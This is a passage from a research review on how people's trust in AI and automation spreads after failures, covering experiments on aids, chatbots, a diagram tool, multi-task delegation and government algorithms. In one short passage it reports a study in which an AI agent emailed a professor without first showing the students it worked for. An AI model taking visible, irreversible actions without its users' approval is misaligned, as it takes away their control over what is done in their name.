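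The most recent test is Jackson's (2026) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants monitored two drones while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. One drone was perfectly reliable and the other was 60% or 90% reliable. Distrust spread again, as the low-reliability drone reduced both trust in the perfect drone and use of it.

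Lopez and colleagues suggest that people fall back on system-wide trust when time pressure, a hard main task or a second task leaves them little freedom to decide how to use the automation. Jackson's result fits that account, but Rice and Geels found system-wide trust with a single task, so a second task can't be necessary. Lopez and colleagues also point out that three of the few studies to find component-specific trust ran over several days. Most of the others gave novices about an hour or less with the machines, and people may stop treating the machines as a unit as they learn how each one performs.

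### One assistant in four rooms

The gauge experiments use separate aids, but an AI's user usually deals with a single system. Lopez and colleagues' own experiment compares the two arrangements. In a simulated smart home, 82 students set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant to do it. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All the lights worked for the first 12 trials. During the next 48, the living-room automation worked 60% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure and named the room.

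The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and the share of trials in which students delegated the job. The figures for the three reliable rooms are averages of the published figures for each room.

| | One assistant: before | One assistant: after | Four assistants: before | Four assistants: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust, reliable rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
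| Use, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use, reliable rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four assistants, trust fell significantly only in the living room. With one assistant, trust fell in the living room and rose in the other three rooms. Lopez and colleagues interpret the single-assistant result as system-wide trust, since a fault in one room changed trust in every room. By the test we have been using, this result is the opposite of a global trust loss, because trust and use rose in the reliable rooms.

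Practice with the system could raise trust in rooms that keep working, and no group had a living room that stayed reliable for all 60 trials. But practice alone should have raised trust in both groups. Students with one assistant may instead have compared its performance across rooms and concluded that it had trouble only with the living room. The evidence from behaviour is weaker, because use of the reliable rooms' automation rose significantly when the researchers combined the groups, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .295).

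The task was also very easy. Students' confidence that they could manage without the automation averaged above 90 out of 100, so the assistant mainly saved them effort, and they had no reason to fear that rejecting it would lead to mistakes. The gardener, by contrast, is less accurate than her app on grown plants.

### What passengers say

Winter and colleagues asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks drop by mistake. These participants reported less trust in the masks, and also in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens, than people who read about an uneventful flight (p = .003). For most of these other devices, trust fell nearly as much as it did for the masks. Rice and colleagues also found that the loss of trust spread to other devices, both among 94 Americans who read the same story and among 120 who read about a rental car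 with a faulty low-fuel light. In both of these surveys, though, the size of the drop differed significantly between devices.

These statements are about imagined trips, and the people who made them had no real decision to make. A modest loss of trust in the rest of the aircraft could also be sensible. The passengers had no record of the autopilot's reliability, and a false mask deployment is some evidence of careless maintenance by the airline, which also maintains the landing gear.

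### From separate gauges to a single AI

Participants in the gauge experiments could see which aid made each recommendation, so confusion between aids can't explain why lower reliance spread among the gauges. But the gardener must judge for herself which plants are seedlings, and when an AI's regions are unlabeled like this, confusing them could add to the spread.

The same fall in reliance may also be more reasonable with an AI. Its performance in two areas depends on one model, often trained on the same data for both, so a weakness in one area can suggest weaknesses in the other. This is less true of independent aids with known records. The operators in Muir and Moray's study made roughly this distinction, since their distrust spread within a component but not to other components. If users see an AI as a single component with many functions, we should expect their distrust to spread to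 all of them.

The smart-home students had a single assistant and still distinguished its failures from its successes. They had help that few AI users get, because each job belonged to a named room and the assistant reported the outcome of every job they delegated. Rice and Geels's participants had separate gauges and accurate reliability figures, but distrust still spread. Labels and accuracy figures may be necessary to contain distrust, but they aren't always enough.

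The perfect aids in the gauge experiments also never made mistakes, so participants had no new reason to distrust them. A real AI makes some mistakes even on the tasks it does well. After the gardener has heard about the AI's failures on seedlings, she may take each error on a grown plant as proof that the problem was never limited to seedlings.

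## Failures on tasks that people find easy

If the gardener's app labels a sunflower in full bloom as a weed, she may decide that she can't trust it with any plant. If it makes the same mistake with a full-grown but obscure grass, she may excuse it, because she couldn't have named the grass either. There was a hint of the same habit in the recognition test described earlier, where a wrong recommendation lowered trust marginally more when participants had first picked the right picture themselves.

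Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for an AI too, a habit they call *human projection*. People therefore treat a failure on an easy task as strong evidence that the AI is generally incompetent, and a success on a hard task as strong evidence that it is generally competent. If they are right, people should be especially likely to lose trust in an AI on all tasks when many of its failures are on tasks that look easy.

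### Why the inference works for students

The first of the theory's two parts is that people judge an AI's performance in a subject by a single level of ability. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Designers of school tests use models like this to grade students. People seem to apply a similar model to machines, since participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

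The second part concerns what counts as difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI

The weight *λ* is the degree of projection. At 0, the person judges a task's difficulty by how hard it is for the AI, and at 1, entirely by how hard it is for people.

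A teacher can be right to worry more when a new student fails an easy question than when they fail a hard one. Suppose the student is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong students get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and weak students get 80% and 20%. The teacher should therefore give the student a 40% chance of getting a hard question right. If the student then fails an easy question, which weak students do ten times as often as strong ones, that estimate should fall to 24%. If the student instead fails a hard question, which weak students do only twice as often, it should fall to 33%.

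Now suppose a user has a new AI that is no more likely to fail on questions that people find hard. She thinks it is equally likely to be a good AI, which gets 90% of both easy and hard questions right, or a poor one, which gets 60% of both right. She should start by estimating a 75% chance that it will answer a hard question correctly. A poor AI fails four times as often as a good one on both kinds of question, so one failure on either kind should lower her estimate to 66%.

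If a user assumes that AIs find the same questions hard as people do, she will expect a good AI to get 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones right, and a poor AI 80% and 40%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the averages are still 90% and 60%, but she will draw very different conclusions from a failure.

| Estimated success on a hard question | Before any failure | After an easy failure | After a hard failure |
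|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 40% | 24% | 33% |
| AI, judged correctly | 75% | 66% | 66% |
| AI, judged like a student | 61% | 44% | 50% |

If she gets 47% of hard questions right by herself, the easy failure, but not the hard one, will lead her to stop using the AI for them, even though she should still expect it to do much better than she does. An easy failure is even weaker evidence about hard questions if it comes from a narrow fault that doesn't affect them, such as misreading clock times.

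Projecting human difficulty onto an AI is sometimes sensible too. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that poor light, distance and motion blur make it harder for AI systems to detect people on the track, and that humans can often predict which images an AI will misclassify. Other mistakes by AI systems baffle people. A user who doesn't know which kind of mistake her AI tends to make may have no better guide than what people find difficult.

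Dreyfuss and Raux wrote in an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, that people "over-infer" from AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. In the 2025 version, they take no position on whether projection is an error, because relying on a familiar pattern may be rational for someone who knows little about how an AI works.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers in school maths

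To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people poorly predicted an AI's performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international maths test for schools and measured each question's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty. That model is long out of date, so its scores don't show how well current systems perform, but the experiment was about how people reason from an AI's failures.

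In December 2023, 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. The researchers paid them for accurate estimates. On average, participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones, before they had seen it fail at anything.

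Each participant then estimated the chance of success on one of the ten hardest questions, saw the result on a different question, and estimated again. The researchers randomized whether the second question was easy or hard and whether the result was a success or a failure. About 810 participants made these estimates for ChatGPT and 231 for a person.

Beliefs fell further after failures on easier questions. For ChatGPT, each extra point of difficulty in the failed question reduced the fall by 0.076 points. The easy and hard failures differed by about 68 points of difficulty on average, so an easy failure lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a hard one did. The statistical uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of about 1 to 9 points. The same calculation gives the other effects:

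| Effect on the estimate for a hard question | ChatGPT | Random person |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall when the failed question was easy | 5 points | 11 points |
| Extra rise when the solved question was hard | 13 points | 16 points |

The second estimate was always about a hard question, so a participant who responded selectively would have lowered it more after a hard failure than after an easy one. Participants instead lowered it more after an easy failure, so doubt spread from easy questions to hard ones, where ChatGPT was far more accurate than people. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the similarity between two hard questions may have offset part of this effect, which could explain why the difficulty of the other question mattered less after a failure than after a success.

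Five points would rarely change what a sensible person does, though. Participants gave a random person only about a 30% chance of answering the hardest questions correctly, so most people who gave ChatGPT a 65% chance could have lowered their estimate by much more and still preferred it to a random person. The experiment also measured beliefs, not reliance, and every group saw a result. It shows how much lower people's estimates were after an easy failure than after a hard one, but not how much either kind of failure lowers reliance compared with no failure.

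### All or nothing

A person who judges an AI by one level of ability will find it hard to use it for only some tasks. If the AI beats people on hard questions, she will conclude that it is more able than they are and must beat them on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, someone who reasons entirely this way never settles on using the AI for only one kind of task, even when that would be best. She may also settle on not using it at all, because she then gets no evidence that could change her mind.

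An experiment in August 2024 used two sets of maths questions. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to either a person or the AI, and learned whether the one they chose had answered correctly. They then decided who would answer ten more questions from each set.

Some participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers. Others saw a "black box" AI with no human features. The researchers expected the black box to reduce projection.

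| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard questions only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for all questions | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| People for hard questions | 10.1 or less | 11% | 12% |

The human-like presentation more than doubled the share of participants who used the AI for everything (p = .016). These participants relied on the AI too much, seemingly because its success on hard questions raised their opinion of it on easy ones. In both groups, only about one in nine participants gave up the AI on hard questions, where it was nearly three times as accurate as people.

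The experiment's design made it unlikely that people would rely on the AI less across all tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to encourage overuse, and the AI was no less accurate on easy questions than on hard ones, so it had no failure region in the sense used here. An earlier sample of 309 people also used the human-like AI for everything more often, but the black box did not lead more of them to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which set of questions people found harder, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the sample in the table.

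### A chatbot that misunderstands parents

The clearest evidence that a strange error can reduce use comes from an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each user's question to the closest one in a set of prewritten questions and shows its answer. People have checked all the answers, so Dewey's typical mistake is to show good advice that answers a different question.

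Some of these mistakes look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless but understandable. An answer about brands of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux had parents rate real conversations and found five pairs in which two users asked the same question and got equally useless answers, but one answer was a much more reasonable misunderstanding than the other.

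They then recruited 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child, or were trying for one. Everyone saw the same three helpful answers, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for about half of the participants and unreasonable ones for the rest. Participants estimated how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it. At the end, they could take a link either to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles.

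| | Reasonable mistakes | Unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to Dewey | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Estimates of Dewey's accuracy dropped 80% more after unreasonable mistakes than after reasonable ones, and trust dropped 75% more. The difference in links chosen is clearly significant (p = .005), but the difference in later use, about 15 people against 6, is only just significant (p = .045).

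Participants who turned Dewey down did so for any question they might have had, so this is a general loss of reliance. They may not have lost much, because the alternative was a large set of good articles. The two useless answers also didn't belong to any kind of question that a parent could learn to avoid. Participants had no way to rely on Dewey selectively, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept using it for other topics if they had known where it went wrong.

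Unreasonable mistakes are arguably also safer than reasonable ones, because they are easier to notice. A parent who asks for a car seat recommendation and gets advice about baby food will notice the error. If people lose the most trust over the errors they can most easily catch, they may stop using an AI even though they could have compensated for its weaknesses.

### Errors that people catch

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, tested how well people cope with such errors. Its 225 participants each read 30 sentences in which shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Each sentence was labelled with one of the two products, and participants said whether they agreed with the label. They did not learn whether they were right, or that the labels were supposed to come from a machine.

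Most participants saw the same ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences. "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" is easy, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could describe either product. For three of the groups, 22 of the 30 labels were correct, and all eight errors were on one type of sentence. Afterwards, participants estimated how many labels had been correct.

| Type of sentence with the errors | Estimated accuracy | Agreement, all sentences | Agreement, easy | Agreement, difficult | Agreement, impossible |
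|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 64% | 21% | 91% | 80% |
| Difficult | 73% | 79% | 100% | 58% | 78% |
| Impossible | 78% | 86% | 99% | 90% | 67% |

The labels were 73% accurate in all three groups, but participants thought they were least accurate when the errors fell on easy sentences. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more readily, which would be an effect of error salience. The agreement figures suggest a simpler cause, which is that participants noticed more of the errors when the sentences were easy. When the errors fell on easy sentences, participants accepted 64% of the labels and estimated that 66% were correct, so they gave the errors no extra weight. When the errors fell on impossible sentences, participants missed many of them, accepting two thirds of the labels on those sentences when only a fifth were correct.

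These results also allow a rough version of the test for global trust loss. When the errors fell on easy sentences, those sentences were the failure region. There, 20% of the labels were correct and participants agreed with 21%. The difficult and impossible sentences were a strong region, where every label was correct. People working alone had correctly labeled only about 70–80% of the difficult sentences and 40–60% of the impossible ones. Participants agreed with about 86% of the labels in the strong region. Another group saw the same 30 sentences with no labeling errors and agreed with 89% of all the labels. If that group accepted nearly all the labels on easy sentences, it must have accepted about 84% of those on the difficult and impossible ones.

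People who saw obvious errors thought less of the labels overall but did not reject more of the good ones. The evidence is modest, because participants read each sentence alongside its label and had no money at stake. They might also have treated the labels differently if they had been told that an AI produced them. Several participants said they agreed with the label whenever they were unsure.

### Paying to use a diagram tool

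The most direct challenge to the theory comes from Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They were interested in the "jagged frontier", the tendency of AI systems to fail at some things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. Drawing on work by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux, they predicted before collecting data that errors on easy tasks would reduce use more than errors on hard tasks.

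The 577 participants, all adults in the United States, first watched an AI tool try to make ten diagrams from another person's written instructions. The simplest diagram was a line of three boxes, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. Depending on the group, the tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary of the results.

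Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on each of eight new diagrams, knowing that they would earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth to the participant. For someone who cares only about average winnings, that is $0.50 times the probability of success.

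| Errors in ten demonstrations | Value of a bid at the demonstrated success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| One | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| Five | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More errors lowered bids by a small but statistically significant amount. Participants who saw the tool make five errors, failing half the time, bid $0.06 less than those who saw it make one, although the success rates they saw made the tool worth $0.20 less. Even those who saw only one error bid far less than the tool's record justified.

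These low bids are not necessarily underreliance, because they are not strictly comparable to the demonstrated success rates. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and they didn't find out whether their instructions had worked until the end of the study. Someone who had watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten with another person's instructions could reasonably expect to do worse with her own.

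Participants bid $0.23 on average after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = .161). The gap did not grow when there were several errors, although Anthis and colleagues had also predicted that it would.

This result is weaker evidence against projection than it looks, because the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of about $0.05 in bids. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people's estimates of success fell by an extra 5 percentage points after an easy failure. A 5-point difference between the groups here would be worth only $0.025. Bids also moved only about 30% as far as the demonstrated success rates implied they should, which would shrink the difference to less than a cent. The result does count against a large effect, at least for diagrams, where the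 gap between easy and hard may have felt smaller than the gap between primary-school arithmetic and the hardest high-school maths.

Another result suggests that the difficulty of the failed task still mattered. Before and after the experiment, participants answered a questionnaire about *performance expectancy*, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Errors on easy diagrams lowered their ratings more than errors on hard ones did (p = .036). The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .07. The questions were about AI in general, so they measured a broader attitude than willingness to use the diagram tool.

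The other result is that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less after seeing five errors if those errors were on easy diagrams. In that case, they also bid $0.09 less than people who followed AI more closely. Perhaps people who follow AI already know that it can fail at simple things. Anthis and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, and only with five errors, so confirming it would require a new experiment.

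The main difficulty in telling whether distrust spread is that the reported tests pool bids over all eight diagrams, which ranged from easy to hard. A participant might see the tool fail on all five of the simplest diagrams and succeed on all five of the most complex. If she learns the pattern, she should bid almost nothing for simple diagrams and nearly $0.50 for complex ones. If she notices only that half the attempts failed, she should bid $0.25 for every diagram. With equal numbers of simple and complex diagrams, both strategies produce an average bid of about $0.25, although the first limits distrust to the simple diagrams and the second spreads it evenly over all of them.

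The pooled bids therefore can't show whether reliance fell on the kind of diagram that the tool had drawn without error. Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could separate the bids by difficulty. Even then, they could only compare people who had seen more errors with people who had seen fewer, since every group saw at least one error.

### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues distinguish two properties of an AI's pattern of errors to explain why it mattered so little where the errors occurred. *Alignment* is how well the pattern matches what the user expected. *Clarity* is how certain the user is about what the AI can and can't do.

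An AI can match people's expectations, and its users can be clear about where it fails, even if it doesn't resemble a person. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but everyone expects this, so people use calculators without hesitation. A chatbot that writes fluent essays but miscounts the letters in a word doesn't match most people's expectations. Its users can still become clear about where it fails, through long experience or because the pattern is easy to notice.

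In the diagram experiment, errors on simple diagrams were more surprising than errors on complex ones, but both patterns were about equally easy to see. Anthis and colleagues think participants in both groups therefore ended up about equally certain of what the tool could do, and that this certainty may matter more for reliance than whether the pattern was surprising. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure how clear the patterns were to participants.

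If they are right, the gardener might forgive her app for failing on sunflowers if she knew it always did. She would be less forgiving of an app that failed on the same number of plants for no reason she could discover, even if all of them were obscure grasses. The theory of projection predicts the opposite, because she would conclude from the failures on sunflowers that the app had little ability of any kind.

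However, Anthis and colleagues define clarity as certainty, and a user can be certain of something false. In the school maths experiment, 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, although it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level. Someone who is sure that an AI can't fail on easy questions has clarity until it fails one, and may then lose more trust in it than someone who had doubts.

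Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate the two properties. It would vary both the difficulty of the failed tasks, as before, and how easily participants could discover the pattern in the failures. Some errors might depend on an inconspicuous feature, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. Some participants would receive a description of where the tool fails, which would make the pattern clearer without making the failures less surprising. The researchers expect a pattern people can't make out to reduce reliance more than one that merely defies their expectations.

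## Failures that spread to other tasks and other systems

The diagram tool and the aids on the gauge panels each did one task. A general-purpose assistant may correct a user's essay and then plan her holiday in the same chat window. If it corrects the essay badly, she has to decide whether to trust it less with the holiday. She faces a similar decision about her own assistant when she reads that another company's has failed. In these cases the failure region is a whole task or a whole system, so she can easily tell where it ends, but she has to judge how much she can infer from a failure inside it about other tasks or systems.

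### One AI, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* with 240 adults in the United States. Participants worked with what looked like a single AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatically correct, planning one-day trips, and using everyday knowledge to answer questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right on 30% of the sentences (random guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%), 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures.

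Participants did all three tasks, with ten questions per task, in one of the six possible orders. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, and they earned a bonus for good performance. The screen then showed the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had answered themselves. Participants who gave up on the AI therefore kept getting evidence about it, unlike someone who stops opening an AI app.

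Before the first question of each task and after every question, participants also estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI would get the next question right. The study therefore measured both their decisions to delegate and their beliefs about the AI's performance.

### How much belief carried over

Participants who finished one task with a higher opinion of the AI also started the next with a higher opinion. Biswas and colleagues estimate that a 10-point difference at the end of one task carried over as a 3–4 point difference at the start of the next, though their full set of analyses gives a wider range.

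| What the researchers compared | Change in starting belief for every 10 points |
|---|---|
| Belief at the end of the previous task, all participants pooled | 4.3 |
| The same, with partial allowance for differences between people | 3.0 |
| The same, within each participant only | 0.4 (not significant) |
| The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 |

The first two figures partly reflect differences between people. Someone who thinks well of AI in general will rate it highly at the end of one task and the start of the next, even if she carries nothing over. These differences were large, with each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation going with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. The carry-over remained when the researchers controlled for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of hard thinking, but they did not include willingness to trust in that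 check.

The third figure removes lasting differences between people but is probably too low. A participant who happens to start her second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it with a higher one too. Her starting belief will then seem to drop between the second and third tasks, while the belief she carries over from the previous task has gone up. This pushes the estimate towards zero or below.

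The last figure is the most trustworthy, because the researchers assigned the order of tasks at random. It implies that people who did travel planning right after the grammar task expected about 5 points less of the AI than people who did it right after the pictures. Even this may understate the effect of a first bad experience, because by the third task everyone had done both of the others and differed only in which came last. If that order didn't affect their expectations, the whole effect arose at the start of the second task, where it would have been about 11 points. However, the low accuracy always occurred on grammar, so the study can't show whether the effect came from the AI failing often or from its failing at grammar in particular.

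### Was it too much?

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational, reasoning that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard is too strict when one AI does all the tasks, because a badly built AI may well be bad at several of them.

Suppose a user starts with no idea how accurate the AI is. After ten answers, she should estimate its accuracy on that task at about 33% if three were right and 83% if nine were, a difference of 50 points. If she thinks an AI's accuracies on two tasks have a correlation of *r*, her starting estimates for the next task should differ by about 50*r* points between these two cases. A difference of 5 to 11 points therefore fits a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, but participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated. If a user expected a correlation of 0.7, the difference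 should have been 35 points.

So the carry-over traceable to the AI's performance was modest, and a careful reasoner might have carried over more. It was still unhelpful with this AI, which the researchers had built to be terrible at one task and excellent at another. Participants could not have known that in advance.

The study does not show that poor performance carried over more strongly than good performance. Biswas and colleagues fitted a single straight line to the starting beliefs, which assumes that the two carry over equally. One of their additional analyses hints at the reverse. People starting the picture questions had just seen the AI do worse on another task, and their starting belief was about 6 points higher than their final belief about that task. People starting the grammar task had just seen the AI do better, and their starting belief was about 3 points lower than their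 final belief about the previous task, which was not a significant drop. Low opinions may therefore have risen more than high opinions fell. But the two groups were starting different tasks, and they may simply have expected an AI to do better on pictures than on grammar.

### Slow correction

A mistaken starting belief does little harm if the user soon corrects it. To measure how fast participants did this, the researchers asked them before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The closer together these two beliefs were, the more firmly the person held her current one. From these responses the researchers calculated how far Bayes' rule would move each person's belief after each AI answer. Actual beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far (47–52%, depending on which participants' responses the researchers accepted as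 consistent).

A user might expect the AI to be right on 70% of sentences and hold that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. She then sees it get three out of ten right. She should lower her estimate to 50% under Bayes' rule. If she moves half as far, her estimate will be 60%, twice the true figure of 30%.

Some of this weak updating may come from the measurement, because people's answers about what they would believe are noisy, and noise in that benchmark makes their updating look weaker than it is. But the bids for the diagram tool also moved much less than the success rates people had seen.

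A user who updates slowly loses less trust at first when the AI fails, so she takes less distrust to the next task, but that distrust lasts longer. If the user in the example starts the next task 5 points too low, she will still be almost 4 points too low after ten answers.

### From belief to delegation

Participants who expected the AI to perform better delegated more. Among those with the same expectations of the AI, people who were more confident in themselves delegated less. Expectations of the AI mattered most on grammar and least on the picture questions, where the AI performed best and people already delegated often.

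By a rough estimate from these results, a user who delegates travel planning half the time would do so about 46–48% of the time if the spread of doubt lowered their belief in the AI by 5 to 11 points. This drop is small, and it would shrink as the user saw more of the AI's answers.

The estimate combines two separate results, since Biswas and colleagues do not directly compare delegation between people who had come from a worse task and people who had come from a better one. A proper test for a global trust loss would compare delegation on the picture questions between participants who did them first and participants who had just done the grammar task. The experiment's design allows this comparison, and the researchers have promised to release the data. The test would also need people's own accuracy on the pictures, to confirm that the AI was the better choice there.

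A smaller study suggests that users can judge an AI separately on each task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The students would let it search for a document or plan a schedule with little supervision. When it emailed a professor, their trust fell to 3.10 out of 5, and their wish to approve its actions first averaged 4.65.

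This distrust came from the agent doing something visible and irreversible without showing the students first, not from its mistakes. Some students regretted delegating even when they rated the result a success. The students' ratings show that people can trust one AI to different degrees for different jobs. But Pochampally and colleagues did not vary the agent's accuracy, so they did not test whether people would still do this after watching it fail at one of those jobs.

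### Unrelated algorithms

Seeing one algorithm perform badly may also make people averse to unrelated ones. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed a survey-based experiment to test this in *One Bad Apple*, a short conference paper. Participants worked on several tasks with the help of algorithms. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues, the tasks included forecasting and sorting items into categories, and poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use the others. The summary gives no effect size, so we can't tell from it whether people gave up much good advice.

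Richardson and colleagues propose that the mechanism is *human-AI collective efficacy*, which is roughly a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. If a bad experience lowers this confidence, the user may rely less on the second algorithm even if she doesn't believe it resembles the first, because she may have concluded that she and algorithms don't work well together. Telling her that a different company built the second one would then do little to reassure her. Research on government algorithms points to another mechanism, in which such reassurance should work very well.

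### From one state's algorithm to another's

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, some participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. The state then used an algorithm to recalculate her hours, and it cut them to 32 without explanation. Other participants read the same story with a person in place of the algorithm. Everyone then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, working for the state of Kentucky would make wrong calculations.

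| Public service | Participants | Next algorithm will err | Next person will err | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud detection | 202 with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
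| Aid to poor families | 201 parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At 0.35, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60% of the time, and at 0.65, about 68% of the time. The participants with a technical background showed the effect as strongly as a representative sample did, and in the unemployment study, scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference to it.

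Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference*, the tendency to generalize an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than a person's failure to other people. But the studies didn't include a group that read about no failure, so they can't show how much the Arkansas story lowered readers' opinions of the algorithm in Kentucky. Some readers may have already expected algorithms to make mistakes about benefits.

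The researchers partly addressed this problem in the unemployment study by telling everyone that 35–40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, but the gap remained. That figure covered the whole programme, so a reader could still have assumed that algorithms made more than their share of the errors.

### Why algorithms seem alike

Longoni and colleagues favour an explanation from social psychology. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. If they see algorithms as another group, they will treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the rest, but one clerk's failure as evidence about that clerk.

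Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people doing the same job (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7). In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. That analysis is suggestive at best, because participants rated similarity after predicting the next failure and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

An experiment with 403 people gives stronger evidence. Half of them also read that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the number of errors expected of the next algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, while the number expected of the next person hardly changed (4.39 and 4.45). The gap between algorithm and person was no longer significant. If people simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard, the gap should have remained.

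The drop of 0.64 points is also the closest these studies come to measuring the spread itself, since it shows how much of the judgement depended on assuming the algorithms were similar. The figure may be too large, because telling participants that the algorithms have almost nothing in common comes close to telling them which answer the researchers expect.

The gap was larger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology, and it was significant only for those who scored above about 3.2 on a five-point scale of discomfort. The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision (4.30, against 5.39 for an algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person alone). The researchers take this to mean that human oversight stops transference. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, so their opinion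 of the algorithm may have been just as low.

### Would people apply?

Participants in three of the studies said whether they would apply for a service they needed if their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to handle it. Answers are on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more reluctance. The last column gives the share of the gap attributed to expected errors.

| Service | Algorithm | Person | Share due to expected errors |
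|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 25% |
| Aid to poor families | 3.97 | 2.93 | 30% |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 | 24% |

About three quarters of the extra reluctance therefore had some other source, such as a preference for dealing with a person. Participants were also giving opinions about hypothetical cases, so nobody applied for a benefit or gave one up. A parent who needs the money may well apply regardless of who or what calculates the amount. Like the answers from passengers who imagined falling oxygen masks, these answers are weaker evidence than the delegation choices in the three-task experiment, where a wrong decision could cost participants part of their bonus.

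### Unreasonable, or ill-matched?

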